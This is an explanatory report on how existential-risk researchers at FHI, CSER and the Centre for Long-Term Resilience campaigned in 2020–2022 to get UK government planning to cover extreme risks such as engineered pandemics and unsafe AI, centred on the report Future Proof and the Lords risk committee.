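# The 2020–2022 campaign by existential-risk researchers to put extreme-risk planning into UK government

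## Extreme risks and how the UK government planned for them in 2020

Between 2020 and 2022, a small group of researchers who study threats to human survival tried to get the British government to plan for such threats. Most worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a new London think tank first called Alpenglow, was also part of the campaign. The campaigners wanted ordinary national planning to cover catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and unsafe artificial intelligence, with officials accountable for them and money for prevention.

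*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), the campaign's main text, came out on 2 June 2021. It made 19 recommendations: four on biological threats, five on AI, six on how government manages risk and four on research funding. Toby Ord was a philosopher at FHI. Angus Mercer ran CLTR and had worked in the Secretary of State's office at the Department for International Development. Sophie Dannreuther, CLTR's director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Eight other people contributed sections. The group asked for action within twelve months and thought that a few tens of millions of pounds would pay for a great deal of progress.

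### Three kinds of risk

Ord and colleagues use "extreme risk" to mean a high-impact threat with global reach. Storms in the winter of 2015–16 flooded 17,600 British properties and did about £1.6 billion of damage, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), the government's public list of dangers. The storms were a serious emergency but far from an extreme risk, because the damage was local.

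A global catastrophic risk could cause very great loss of life or value across the world. Researchers often draw the line at the death of 10% of humanity, though some set it as low as 10 million deaths, as Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, CSER's submission to a House of Lords committee, point out. Covid-19 falls in the gap between the two terms. Ord and colleagues evidently thought of it as an extreme event, because they wrote about getting ready for the next one. But the World Health Organization had counted just over 7 million deaths by March 2024. Even if the true toll is far higher, as Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, thinks likely, it comes nowhere near a tenth of the world's population. (On the 10 million threshold it may well qualify.)

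An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A collapse of civilisation that could never be reversed would count, even if some people survived. Avin and colleagues class the Black Death as a global catastrophe, but it was not an existential one because humanity recovered. By definition, no existential catastrophe has yet happened to humanity, so anyone estimating the odds has no past cases to use.

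### *The Precipice* and its one in six

Toby Ord's *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, published in Britain on 5 March 2020, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a long interview released two days later for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the book's table of estimates. Ord gave one in ten for AI whose goals conflict with humanity's and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. He put nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each, natural pandemics at one in 10,000, and an asteroid or comet at one in a million.

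AI and engineered pandemics make up about four-fifths of Ord's total risk estimate, and they are also the two subjects of the risk-specific half of *Future Proof*. Ord and colleagues said they chose them because climate change and nuclear security already had much more attention from policymakers. That reason is compatible with Ord's numbers but does not depend on them.

The estimate of extinction risk from natural hazards is based on how long humanity has already survived. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or roughly two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1% per century, and Ord estimates from this record that it is less than one in 2,000.

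That reasoning gives no comfort about technologies that have existed for a few decades. For AI, Ord multiplied two judgements: about a 50% chance that somebody builds something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if so, humans lose control of their future. For pandemics, the large gap between natural and engineered ones comes down to intent. Evolution favours viruses that spread, and killing the host is at best a side effect. A weapons programme, or a cult that wants everyone dead, can aim at the killing directly. (Ord thought that research which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them accounted for little of the risk, because its products stay fairly close to the wild types.)

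Ord called these figures "my own subjective estimates" and did not expect the book's account of each risk to compel readers to accept the same ones. Ord gave figures because a word like "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten. For the one in six estimate, Ord assumed that people would recognise the dangers and act on them. If they mostly carried on as before, Ord's estimate was one in three.

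### Who planned for what

British officials already had a system for ranking dangers in 2020. The director of the unit that ran it told a Lords committee that other governments regarded it as a gold standard. Lord Arbuthnot, the committee's chair, later recalled this claim with some irony in the House of Lords.

That unit was the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. It compiled the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified ranking of risks to the UK. Until 2019 there were two classified lists, one of domestic emergencies over the next five years and one of wider security risks over the next twenty. The Secretariat then merged them. From 2008 it also published the National Risk Register, which the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website still describes as the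 external version of the NSRA.

To add a danger to these lists, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but still plausible version of events, and estimated how likely it was and how much harm it would do. The public register then plotted a selection of the results on a grid of impact against likelihood. The 2017 edition considered only events that could plausibly happen within five years. Ord's biggest worries fit badly into such a list, because Ord was thinking about the next hundred years and doubted that an AI catastrophe or the worst kind of engineered pandemic could happen in the next year. The 2017 register has entries for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, but none for AI.

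Under the lead government department rule, each risk too big for local emergency services also had one ministry in charge of planning for it: the Home Office for wildfires, the business department for power cuts, the health department for pandemics. The classified 2019 entry on new diseases, which the Covid-19 inquiry has since released as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2024), is numbered R97-DHSC and names the health department as the risk's owner. Its scenario is an outbreak of a serious airborne infection, and it notes that more than 30 new or newly recognised diseases had appeared in the previous 30 years.

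The department that owned a risk had a lot of freedom. The health department, for example, designed both the disease scenarios and the plans for dealing with them. The Secretariat coordinated, but Katharine Hammond, its director from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that it was not in charge of other departments' preparations. A committee of ministers had once reviewed preparations for all the risks. Hallett found that it last met in February 2017, and the government formally dropped it in July 2019, so no group of ministers was doing this when the pandemic arrived.

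### What Covid-19 exposed

The lists contained two scenarios for a human epidemic. One was pandemic influenza, which officials had ranked as the country's most significant civil emergency risk since 2005. The other was an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new disease other than influenza. The worst-case death tolls of the two scenarios differed greatly.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from a new disease other than influenza |
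|---|---|---|
| 2014, classified | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016, classified | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2017, public register | 20,000 to 750,000 | up to 100 |
| 2019, classified | 820,000 | 200 |

The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) had already given the figure of about 100 deaths, alongside about 2,000 infections. The figure came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, a coronavirus epidemic that health authorities contained. The expert committee that advised on the scenario had warned that it could not estimate anything beyond that scale. The 2019 entry also assumed that basic contact tracing would bring an outbreak under control.

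In January 2023, Lord Arbuthnot compared the register's figure of 100 deaths, in the Lords, with the roughly 211,000 people Covid-19 had by then killed in the UK. The comparison is damaging but slightly unfair. The register did warn of a pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands, though it expected influenza to be the cause. The figure of 100 deaths described an outbreak that stayed small and was not a forecast for a coronavirus pandemic. The lists had no scenario between these two, in which a new disease other than influenza spread like influenza. Hallett calls the omission a fundamental error and does not accept that nobody could have foreseen such a disease, given that SARS and a related virus, MERS, had both appeared within the previous two decades.

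Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, though officials believed they could adapt it to other infections. It assumed that the virus would spread. Planners were to prepare for between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, while the government encouraged people who were well to carry on with their normal lives. The strategy included advice to stay at home and reduce close contacts, but compliance was voluntary, with legal compulsion as a last resort. In Hallett's words, it "stopped far short of a lockdown". On 23 March 2020, eighteen days after *The Precipice* went on sale, the government ordered the population to stay at home.

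The pandemic strengthened the researchers' case. Before 2020 they had been asking officials to worry about things that had never happened, but now they could point to a disaster of a familiar kind that the official system had got badly wrong. Ord and colleagues put the cost at over £300 billion in 2020 alone, based on the rise in the forecast deficit between March and November, and compared it with the tens of millions they were asking for. They also thought they had to hurry, because the public will to prevent the next disaster was a kind of social immune response to the pandemic and would fade as an individual's immunity does. They worried too that ministers would prepare only for another natural outbreak.

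Covid-19 was direct evidence for the researchers' case on pandemics. It was weaker evidence for their case on AI, because it could show that the government's planning system was capable of missing a danger, but not that AI posed one.

Officials have since made the disease scenarios more general. Those in the 2022 NSRA do not depend on influenza, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a pandemic of "disease X", a stand-in name for an unknown pathogen, first among its spotlight risks. Lead departments still exist, although the UK Government (2025) says the Cabinet Office now co-chairs the boards for some catastrophic risks.

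### Main events, 2020 to January 2023

- **5 March 2020:** *The Precipice* goes on sale in the UK.
- **23 March 2020:** The government announces the first national lockdown.
- **January 2021:** The Civil Contingencies Secretariat asks the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of the NSRA.
- **March 2021:** The government publishes the Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, which promises a national resilience strategy.
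- **2 June 2021:** CLTR publishes *Future Proof*.
- **September 2021:** The Royal Academy of Engineering delivers its review.
- **December 2021:** A special Lords committee publishes *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER, had suggested setting up such a committee after seeing how badly prepared Britain was for Covid-19.
- **September 2022:** The Cabinet Office splits the Secretariat into a Resilience Directorate and a separate crisis-response unit. Hallett could find no substantive difference between the old system and the new.
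- **19 December 2022:** The government publishes the UK Government Resilience Framework, its answer to the promise of March 2021.
- **12 January 2023:** The Lords debate the committee's report and the new framework.

### Five grades of adoption

*Future Proof* gave ministers a year. This report gives them until 31 December 2022, which allows almost nineteen months and takes in the Resilience Framework, published less than two weeks before that date. A recommendation counts as adopted if officials had done what it asked by then, and as partly adopted if they had done some of it or a weaker version. It counts as acknowledged if a minister or department accepted that the concern was real but took no action, and as declined if the government refused. The last grade, no public action, covers recommendations that drew no visible response. The central document in this field is classified, so officials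 may have acted on some of these without telling anyone. The grades describe what officials did, whatever their reasons, so a recommendation can count as adopted even if the government would have done the same thing without the researchers.

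## The organisations that took the case to Parliament and ministers

FHI and CSER were university research centres with no formal part in government planning, and officials did not have to read their research. In 2020 Lord Rees was the only leading figure in the campaign with a seat in Parliament. So CLTR briefed officials directly, a cross-party group of MPs and peers took up extreme risks in Parliament, and the academics gave evidence in their own names to committees and consultations.

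### From Alpenglow to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

CLTR dates from 2019, shortly before the pandemic that became its best argument, although some accounts give 2021, when its public name changed. The company behind the think tank, Alpenglow Group Limited, was formed on 11 November 2019, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a profile based on the official company register. It has no shareholders, which is common for British non-profits. Allies in Parliament still called the organisation Alpenglow in their report for the year to May 2020. By spring 2021, the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on recent grants, was calling it the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, "previously named Alpenglow". *Future Proof* came out under the new name a few weeks later, but the company kept the old one.

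Mercer trained as a lawyer and had been head of external affairs and a speechwriter at the Department for International Development. Before that, according to CSER's profile, Mercer helped run a London public affairs consultancy whose clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments and, according to CSER, co-founded HIPE, a network that helps civil servants have more impact in their careers. Dannreuther counts as a co-founder of CLTR but joined its board in December 2020, thirteen months after Mercer.

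The founders' main expertise was in how government works, and much of the technical knowledge came from the board. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED (12308171)* lists three directors who joined in early 2020. Niel Bowerman, an AI policy specialist who had worked for 80,000 Hours, joined in February. Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson followed on 6 March, the day after *The Precipice* went on sale. Nelson worked on biological risks at FHI. Leung had studied AI governance there, later went to work for OpenAI, and stayed on CLTR's board until December 2022. Both contributed to *Future Proof*.

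CLTR then hired its own specialists. Jess Whittlestone, another *Future Proof* contributor, was its head of AI policy by September 2022, and Sophie Rose was its biosecurity policy manager by the following February. Two days after the government released the Resilience Framework, CLTR published a response by Dannreuther and James Ginns.

Most of the early money came from people who already worried about human survival. The largest donor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term future. The EA Infrastructure Fund is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a reference page on the movement's discussion site, gives the figures up to 2022, two of them from CLTR's 2022 annual report.

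| Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | over $2.8 million | three rounds, up to June 2022 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | April 2021 |
| A private foundation | over £1 million | reported in 2022 |
| The Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | reported in 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years | August 2024 |

The private foundation is the odd one out, since its main interests were impact investing, social responsibility and poorer countries.

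The EA Infrastructure Fund called its grant to CLTR preliminary. Michelle Hutchinson, who wrote up the decision, thought CLTR had done well at getting to know researchers and policymakers but worried that research on the long-term future might not produce enough specific policy recommendations. If so, CLTR would have access to officials but little to ask them for. *Future Proof* at least partly addressed this worry by making specific recommendations.

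CLTR's big expansion came after the campaign. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, also offered to match funds CLTR raised elsewhere, up to a further £3 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024). In the year to November 2024, CLTR's staff grew from eight to 15, and it ended that year with £3.84 million in the bank.

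### The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is a club of MPs and peers who share an interest. Parliament recognises APPGs but gives them no powers or budget, so charities or companies pay for many of the active ones. A group has to hold events and maintain a list of members to keep its status.

The APPG for Future Generations began as a student project. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, members of a Cambridge society that CSER had helped start, compared how different countries represent people not yet born. They recommended a parliamentary group as a first step for Britain because it would have direct access to politicians and remain independent of the government. The APPG first met in 2017. CSER supported the launch and agreed to provide the secretariat, the small staff that does a group's work, and Lord Rees became one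 of the first officers.

Students and volunteers ran the APPG for Future Generations for a year and a half. In March 2019 it had 23 members and held an event about every three months, which few parliamentarians attended. Grants then paid for Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, to work on it four days a week, and for Caroline Baylon, who had a background in defence and foresight, to work on it one day a week. Staffing and expenses came to about £38,000 over fifteen months. The group noted in its own report on that period that both could have earned more elsewhere.

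Hilton described the work as "more like being a PA but with a direction setting function". Hilton found politicians who already cared about a related issue, invited speakers they would want to hear, drafted material for them and booked the rooms. The politicians took part in the meetings and appeared on television.

Membership rose to 75 by April 2020 and 100 by January 2021. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) put it at 108 that June, about 7.5% of all MPs and peers. (Natasha Brian had joined as the first full-time employee in spring 2020.) Joining commits a politician to very little, so attendance is probably a better guide to engagement. In 2021 a typical month's events drew 13 parliamentarians, and the staff regarded seven MPs as highly engaged. The members came from every large party, including 38 from Labour and 29 from the governing Conservatives. The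 Conservative members mattered because the government had a large majority.

The group had many of the same funders as CLTR. By June 2022 it had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from the effective altruism movement's funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

Several of the group's efforts failed. Before the general election of December 2019 it organised a letter from FHI and CSER researchers to party leaders and the people drafting manifestos, but saw no sign that anybody had acted on it. A plan to approach the Prime Minister's office fell through at the last minute. The group also spent a great deal of time on Lord Bird's Future Generations Bill, which would have created a commissioner to speak for people not yet born and required the government to assess how new policies would affect them. In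 March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill as it stood.

### How the Lords came to set up a committee on risk

The group's most important success came through the little-known process by which the House of Lords chooses its special inquiry committees. The House appoints a few of these committees each year, and each spends about a year on one subject. Peers suggest subjects by letter, and the Liaison Committee picks which ones to recommend to the House. Competition is stiff, and UK Parliament's *Special Inquiry Committee Proposals for 2021* lists at least 13 letters from March 2020 alone, from bishops, former ministers and others.

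In April 2020 the Liaison Committee paused the usual process so that the Lords could set up a committee on the Covid-19 pandemic, as a speaker recalled in a later debate (Parallel Parliament, *Liaison Committee Report Debate*, 2021). The Liaison Committee then returned to the other proposals, including one for an inquiry into how Britain assesses and plans for risks of every kind. Lord Rees had submitted it with the support of 16 other members of the APPG. Hilton could help with such a proposal, but only a peer could submit one.

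On 13 July 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee held an online hearing on three shortlisted subjects: sport and recreation, the plan for reaching net zero carbon emissions, and risk. The transcript, *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020), shows that members wanted to know whether an inquiry would fill a gap, whether it would duplicate another committee's work and whether a year would be enough.

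Net zero was important, but it did badly on those tests. Lord Lang remarked on the "enormous amount of traffic" on the subject inside and outside Parliament. Lord Tyler was unsure how a new committee would fit with the Committee on Climate Change, which already had a legal duty to advise the government. Baroness Walmsley thought the subject was a big task for one year. Lord Rees spoke last and began by calling Covid-19 a wake-up call. Risk planning had attracted much less attention, which seems to have helped it. Hilton believed that nobody else was asking for an inquiry into the whole system, since most of the attention was on pandemics.

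The Liaison Committee recommended the sport and risk inquiries later that month, and the House agreed to its report on 29 July (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 29th July 2020*, 2020). Hilton later dated the success to April 2020, but according to the parliamentary record the decision came in July. The Lords appointed the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee on 15 October and gave it until the end of November 2021 to report.

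The committee officially focused on more familiar risks than *The Precipice* did. UK Parliament's *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (2020), which announced the committee's appointment, referred to "disruptive national hazards" and gave flooding, heatwaves and global pandemics as examples. It did not mention human extinction or AI. But the committee was also to look at how the government identifies risks and who is responsible for them, which allowed the researchers to raise both topics.

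### What each route could and could not do

CLTR directly briefed the people who write policy, and did so early. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes CLTR's method as "direct policy advice to senior officials" in its list *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. CLTR also arranged for experts to work temporarily inside government and tried to find weaknesses in policies before officials settled on them.

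Hilton and Baylon also used this route. With some help from CLTR, they wrote a paper on the failings of British risk management and shared it with officials. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff told Hilton by email that they would review the method behind the national risk assessment. The government made this public four months later, in the Integrated Review. It is unclear how much the paper influenced the decision.

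But this kind of access lasts only as long as officials want it to. They can ignore a private briefing without explaining why, and outsiders can rarely find out what the adviser asked for.

Parliament was slower and more public. A select committee has a clerk and the formal power to send for people, papers and records, and the government is expected to reply to its report. The APPG had none of these advantages, which is why the Lords committee was so valuable to it. Hilton cited research by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton suggesting that governments implement about 40% of select committee recommendations. That research covered permanent committees of the House of Commons, so it is only a rough guide to a temporary one in the Lords. Ministers can also reject a recommendation in their reply. A special inquiry committee ceases to exist when it reports, as UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select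 Committees do in 2024/25?* explains, so the Liaison Committee has to follow up with ministers by letter. In this case, two and a half years passed between Lord Rees's hearing and the full debate on the committee's report.

Giving academic evidence took the least effort and was the easiest route to defend, because committees and consultations ask for evidence and usually publish it. On 2 December 2020, seven weeks after its appointment, the Lords committee questioned Piers Millett, a senior research fellow at FHI. UK Parliament's *Experts to give evidence on key challenges of the national risk assessment* (2020) lists Millett beside David Alexander, a professor of disaster reduction at University College London, and Ortwin Renn, a German specialist on risk. CSER sent in written evidence, and CLTR later did the same. Between September 2022 and February 2023 it publicised submissions to two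 Commons committees, the government's Office for AI and the Covid-19 inquiry. But whoever asks for evidence also sets the questions. Each witness is one of many, and a good idea goes no further if the committee leaves it out of its report.

The campaign's advantage was that a small number of people could use all three routes. Hilton ran the APPG's secretariat, held a research affiliation at CSER and contributed to *Future Proof*, which the APPG helped to launch. Lord Rees had co-founded CSER, helped to lead the APPG and proposed the committee that later questioned a researcher from FHI. An argument that began in a university could therefore reach officials privately through CLTR and come up again in a parliamentary hearing. This overlap also meant that officials who heard the argument from several sources were not necessarily hearing independent opinions.

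### What became of them

FHI, one of the campaign's two academic bases, closed on 16 April 2024. By the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020 onwards, so it could not grow during the campaign, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

Sam Hilton cut back to one day a week at the APPG in early 2021, after failing to raise enough money to expand it, and Baylon took over in 2022. As its staff changed, the group turned towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. In a retrospective on the project, Hilton admits that its effective altruist funders may for a while have been paying for work that did not closely match their aims. In early 2024 Baylon had to step away because of a family emergency, there was no money for a replacement, and the group lost its registration that March. Baylon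 began to revive it in mid-2025, and it was holding events again by November. Its inquiry into long-term policymaking, which took evidence from former ministers and heads of the civil service, still exists only as a draft. Hilton had feared that the government's promises would lapse without the group to press for them, but found that other organisations had taken over the follow-up.

CLTR grew larger than all the other organisations. It still mainly advises British officials directly, as it did in 2020, but with far more staff. Dannreuther left the board at the end of 2024, a few weeks after Piers Millett, the former FHI witness, joined it. Mercer was still a director in September 2025. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant supports CLTR's general work through 2025 and 2026, with AI and biological risks as the funder's stated interests.

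## Making the case in two government reviews and in Future Proof

The government asked the public for evidence on how to make Britain safer in 2020, for the Integrated Review, and again in 2021, for the National Resilience Strategy. Existential-risk researchers replied both times, and *Future Proof* came out between the two. Their requests grew from a list about biological threats to 19 recommendations on four subjects. They ended with a short plan, in a joint 2022 paper, centred on how government manages risk.

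### Evidence for the Integrated Review

Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the Integrated Review in February 2020. The government paused it in April because of Covid-19 and restarted it in June. The call for evidence that followed, also titled *Integrated Review*, contained eight questions and had a deadline of 11 September 2020. Officials asked what threats and opportunities the country faced, which trends would matter up to 2030, and how Britain could become more resilient to natural hazards and malicious threats. The other questions covered alliances, the armed forces, the running of security policy, the lessons of the previous five years and how to improve national strategy.

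This was not an obvious opportunity for people worried about human extinction. Officials listed the trends they expected to shape the decade, including great-power rivalry, climate change and biodiversity loss. They mentioned Covid-19 mainly as something that made the future harder to predict, and did not mention AI by name. They also looked only ten years ahead, whereas Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* cover a hundred.

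Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran FHI, replied ten days before the deadline. *Integrated Review* (Bostrom, 2020) answered only the question about resilience and covered only biological threats. This is a little surprising, since Bostrom was best known for *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, but biological threats were probably easier to raise when Britain was half a year into a pandemic.

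The reply is five pages long and in places bolder than anything the campaign asked for later. Bostrom wanted hospitals across the country to have metagenomic testing within five years. This testing sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. He also proposed a national register of laboratory accidents and near misses, similar to the airline industry's, and a "no-undercut" rule under which, if one funder refused a project on security grounds, the others would refuse it too. He wanted the government to push "discreetly" for a system in which a few licensed companies handled DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, and nobody else could freely buy a synthesis machine. The reply included no cost estimates. It contained early versions of all four of *Future Proof*'s recommendations on biological threats.

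The researchers' evidence to Parliament dealt more with risk management in general. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's proposal to the new Lords committee on risk, recommended a model that is standard in industry, in which one body owns a risk, a second oversees the owner and a third audits both. Avin and colleagues described to the same committee how CSER defines and classifies extreme risks. Hilton, Ord and Haydn Belfield, who managed academic projects at CSER, based their evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on conversations with current and former civil servants, including government scientists. *Future Proof* later combined this work on the machinery of government with FHI's plans for biological security.

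### What the review promised

The government published the results in March 2021 as *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*. The government promised to review who within it was responsible for biosecurity, check its stockpiles of protective equipment, and increase Britain's core funding for the World Health Organization by 30%, to £340 million over four years. It also wanted to use its G7 presidency to cut the time needed to develop and deploy a vaccine to 100 days. It said national security officials should do more red-teaming, in which a group deliberately attacks a plan to find its weaknesses.

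The commitment that mattered most to the researchers was a comprehensive national resilience strategy. Ord and colleagues report that the government promised it would cover every kind of risk, including "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events". The existing risk lists tended to leave such events out because of their short time horizons. The government had now agreed in principle that national planning should include these events, and *Future Proof* aimed to explain how.

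Ord and colleagues found the review "surprisingly light on AI". It hinted at a new AI strategy and a centre to speed up the adoption of AI, but neither is mainly about safety. They were more disappointed by its treatment of pandemics caused by laboratory accidents or attacks. The review barely mentioned these, they wrote, and put much more emphasis on nuclear weapons. Its health section supports their criticism, since the actions listed there are mostly about Covid-19 vaccines, diseases that spread from animals, drug-resistant infections and medical supplies. Better surveillance and faster vaccines would also help against an engineered virus, but would not stop someone from making one.

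### The argument of *Future Proof*

*Future Proof* came out less than three months after the review, in time for the government's next Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. It opens with endorsements from seven public figures. Baroness Neville-Jones, who sat on Parliament's joint committee on national security, called the cost of many of the changes "a rounding error in any Spending Review". Two of the seven, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had ties to the campaign. Browne, a former Defence Secretary, was a visiting researcher at CSER. A one-page table then lists all 19 recommendations, with costs where available, so a minister could see them without reading the other fifty pages.

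Ord and colleagues begin their argument with the first detonation of an atomic bomb. They write that it gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and that human activity has since posed a greater threat than nature. As evidence of the size of that threat, they cite the one-in-six figure from *The Precipice*. They identify it as Ord's estimate but leave out his reasoning and his warning that it is subjective.

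The researchers accept that the danger in any given year is fairly small. If the one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe were spread evenly over a century, it would be about one in 550 a year, or just under 1% over a five-year parliament. The chance of a global catastrophe that falls short of an existential one is higher. A minister who ignored existential risk altogether would therefore very probably leave office before such a catastrophe happened. This is largely why the researchers wanted permanent institutions and did not simply ask ministers to care more.

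The researchers also claim that the risk is rising because technology is advancing. For biology they give a fairly concrete mechanism, since the tools for building viruses are getting better and spreading to more people. Their case on AI is less direct. They cite, without a reference, a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median forecast for general human-level AI was 2040. A forecast of when such AI will arrive is not an estimate of how dangerous it will be. They add that AI at that level would be an extreme risk if its goals did not match human ones.

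*Future Proof* also says that although nobody can tell which disaster will come next, experts have already identified many of the worst dangers and the best ways to prepare for them. That is much truer of pandemics than of AI. Better diagnostics, stockpiles and faster vaccines are familiar kinds of preparation, even if governments neglect them. On AI, *Future Proof* asks for money to find out whether anyone can design training methods that make a system learn what its designers want. The recommendation may still be a good one, but the research is needed because experts do not yet know how best to prepare.

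The last premise is that public interest in preventing disasters would fade as the pandemic receded. This explains some otherwise odd proposals, all of which would have bound future ministers who no longer had Covid-19 on their minds. Future Proof called for an independent institute on extreme risks with an endowment, so that later governments could not cut its budget. It also called for countries to commit to spending a fixed share of national income on such risks, as NATO members do on defence. A third proposal, substantial but not among the numbered 19, was a legal duty on each new government to confirm its long-term strategy.

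The researchers based much of their case on the government's own ambitions. Johnson's ministers wanted Britain to be a "science and tech superpower", so the researchers stressed that British universities were strong in AI and biotechnology and that the country could easily lead the world on extreme risks. When they asked for a permanent red team, they quoted the Integrated Review's support for red-teaming.

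### Colour ratings and the choice of subjects

*Future Proof* rated each policy area by how much attention the government was giving it. Green meant the area was already an extensive focus of policy, amber that it received limited attention, and red that the government almost entirely neglected it. The table lists these ratings with the number of recommendations and their costs.

| Subject | Rating | Recommendations | With a price | Cost of those with a price |
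|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | amber/red | 4 | 3 | £2 million a year, plus a £3 million prize |
| AI | amber | 5 | 3 | £2.3 million a year |
| Risk management | amber | 6 | 3 | £14.1 million a year |
| Research funding | green/amber | 4 | 1 | £35 million a year |
| Total | | 19 | 10 | £53.4 million a year, plus the prize |

The colours had no scoring method behind them, so they are best read as summary judgements by Ord and colleagues. The amber for AI looks generous. They gave the government credit for setting up an Office for AI, an advisory council and a centre for data ethics. But they also wrote that policymakers mostly discussed bias, transparency and accountability, and that very few resources went into the full range of risks that worried AI safety researchers. If the rating had covered only extreme risks from AI, red would have fitted that description better.

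Future Proof also gave neglect as its reason for covering AI and biological threats instead of climate change and nuclear security. It is reasonable to expect an extra official or an extra million pounds to achieve more on a problem that few people are working on, if something useful can be done about it. For AI, that depends on whether anyone knows how to make it safe. Future Proof did not give climate change or nuclear security a colour rating, so readers could not use the ratings to check the comparison. It still addressed nuclear weapons in a recommendation to keep AI out of the systems that control them.

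### What it would have cost

Ten of the 19 recommendations have a price. Nine are annual costs totalling £53.4 million, and the tenth is a one-off £3 million prize for work on metagenomic testing. Free computing power for researchers working on AI safety and socially useful AI makes up £35 million of the annual total, or almost two-thirds. The other eight annual costs total £18.4 million, and the largest are £8.3 million for the new system of risk management and £5 million for a body to oversee the safety of military software.

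The other nine recommendations have no price, and their likely costs vary widely. Changing the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous weapon would cost almost nothing. Extra funding for AI safety research, biosecurity research and forecasting could be almost any amount, because Ord and colleagues did not say how much more they wanted. They did not name a percentage for the spending target either. For an economy of about £2 trillion, a target of even 0.1% of national income would have meant £2 billion a year, nearly forty times the total for the priced items. They claimed only that a "great deal of progress" was possible for tens of millions, not that the whole plan would cost so little.

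They compare these sums with their figure of over £300 billion for Covid-19, which comes from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster. In March 2020 it expected the government to borrow £55 billion in the 2020–21 financial year, and by November it expected £394 billion, £339 billion more. This increase is a reasonable measure of the damage to the public finances but a poor one of the damage to the country. It includes wages the government paid to people who could not work, which transferred money to households without destroying it. It also leaves out the deaths, the lost schooling and most of the losses that families and businesses bore themselves.

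If £300 billion is about right, though, spending £53.4 million a year would only need to cut the annual chance of a loss on that scale by about one in 5,600 to pay for itself. If such a disaster happens once a century, the average loss is £3 billion a year, and the plan would need to prevent less than 2% of it.

It is unclear whether *Future Proof*'s plan would have cleared it. The size of a disaster shows how much prevention would be worth if it worked, but *Future Proof* doesn't estimate how far any of its recommendations would reduce a risk. Most of the money was also not for pandemics. Biological threats accounted for £2 million a year and the prize. Adding the new risk-management system and the permanent red team, which would have dealt with pandemics among other things, brings the annual figure to £11.1 million. The £35 million for computing would have done nothing about Covid-19, so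 the case for it depends on the harm that AI might do. Britain also has limited power to prevent a pandemic that begins abroad. It can more easily limit the damage at home, but that depends on what ministers decide once the disease arrives.

The comparison is therefore a good reason to spend more than almost nothing on pandemic preparation. But a Treasury official could not use it to judge whether these were the right things to buy, because anyone with a cheap idea for preventing an expensive disaster could make the same comparison.

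### The call for evidence on resilience

The government began work on the promised strategy six weeks after *Future Proof* came out. Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General, launched a call for evidence on 13 July 2021 at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. In the speech, *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021* (Mordaunt, 2021), the minister said that international work on existential risk was relatively new and that the government needed to follow organisations such as "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity". Mordaunt meant the Future of Humanity Institute, and accurately described its subject as humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters on an unprecedented scale. The researchers later quoted the passage in their own work. However, Mordaunt's foreword to the consultation document does not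 mention the institute or existential risk.

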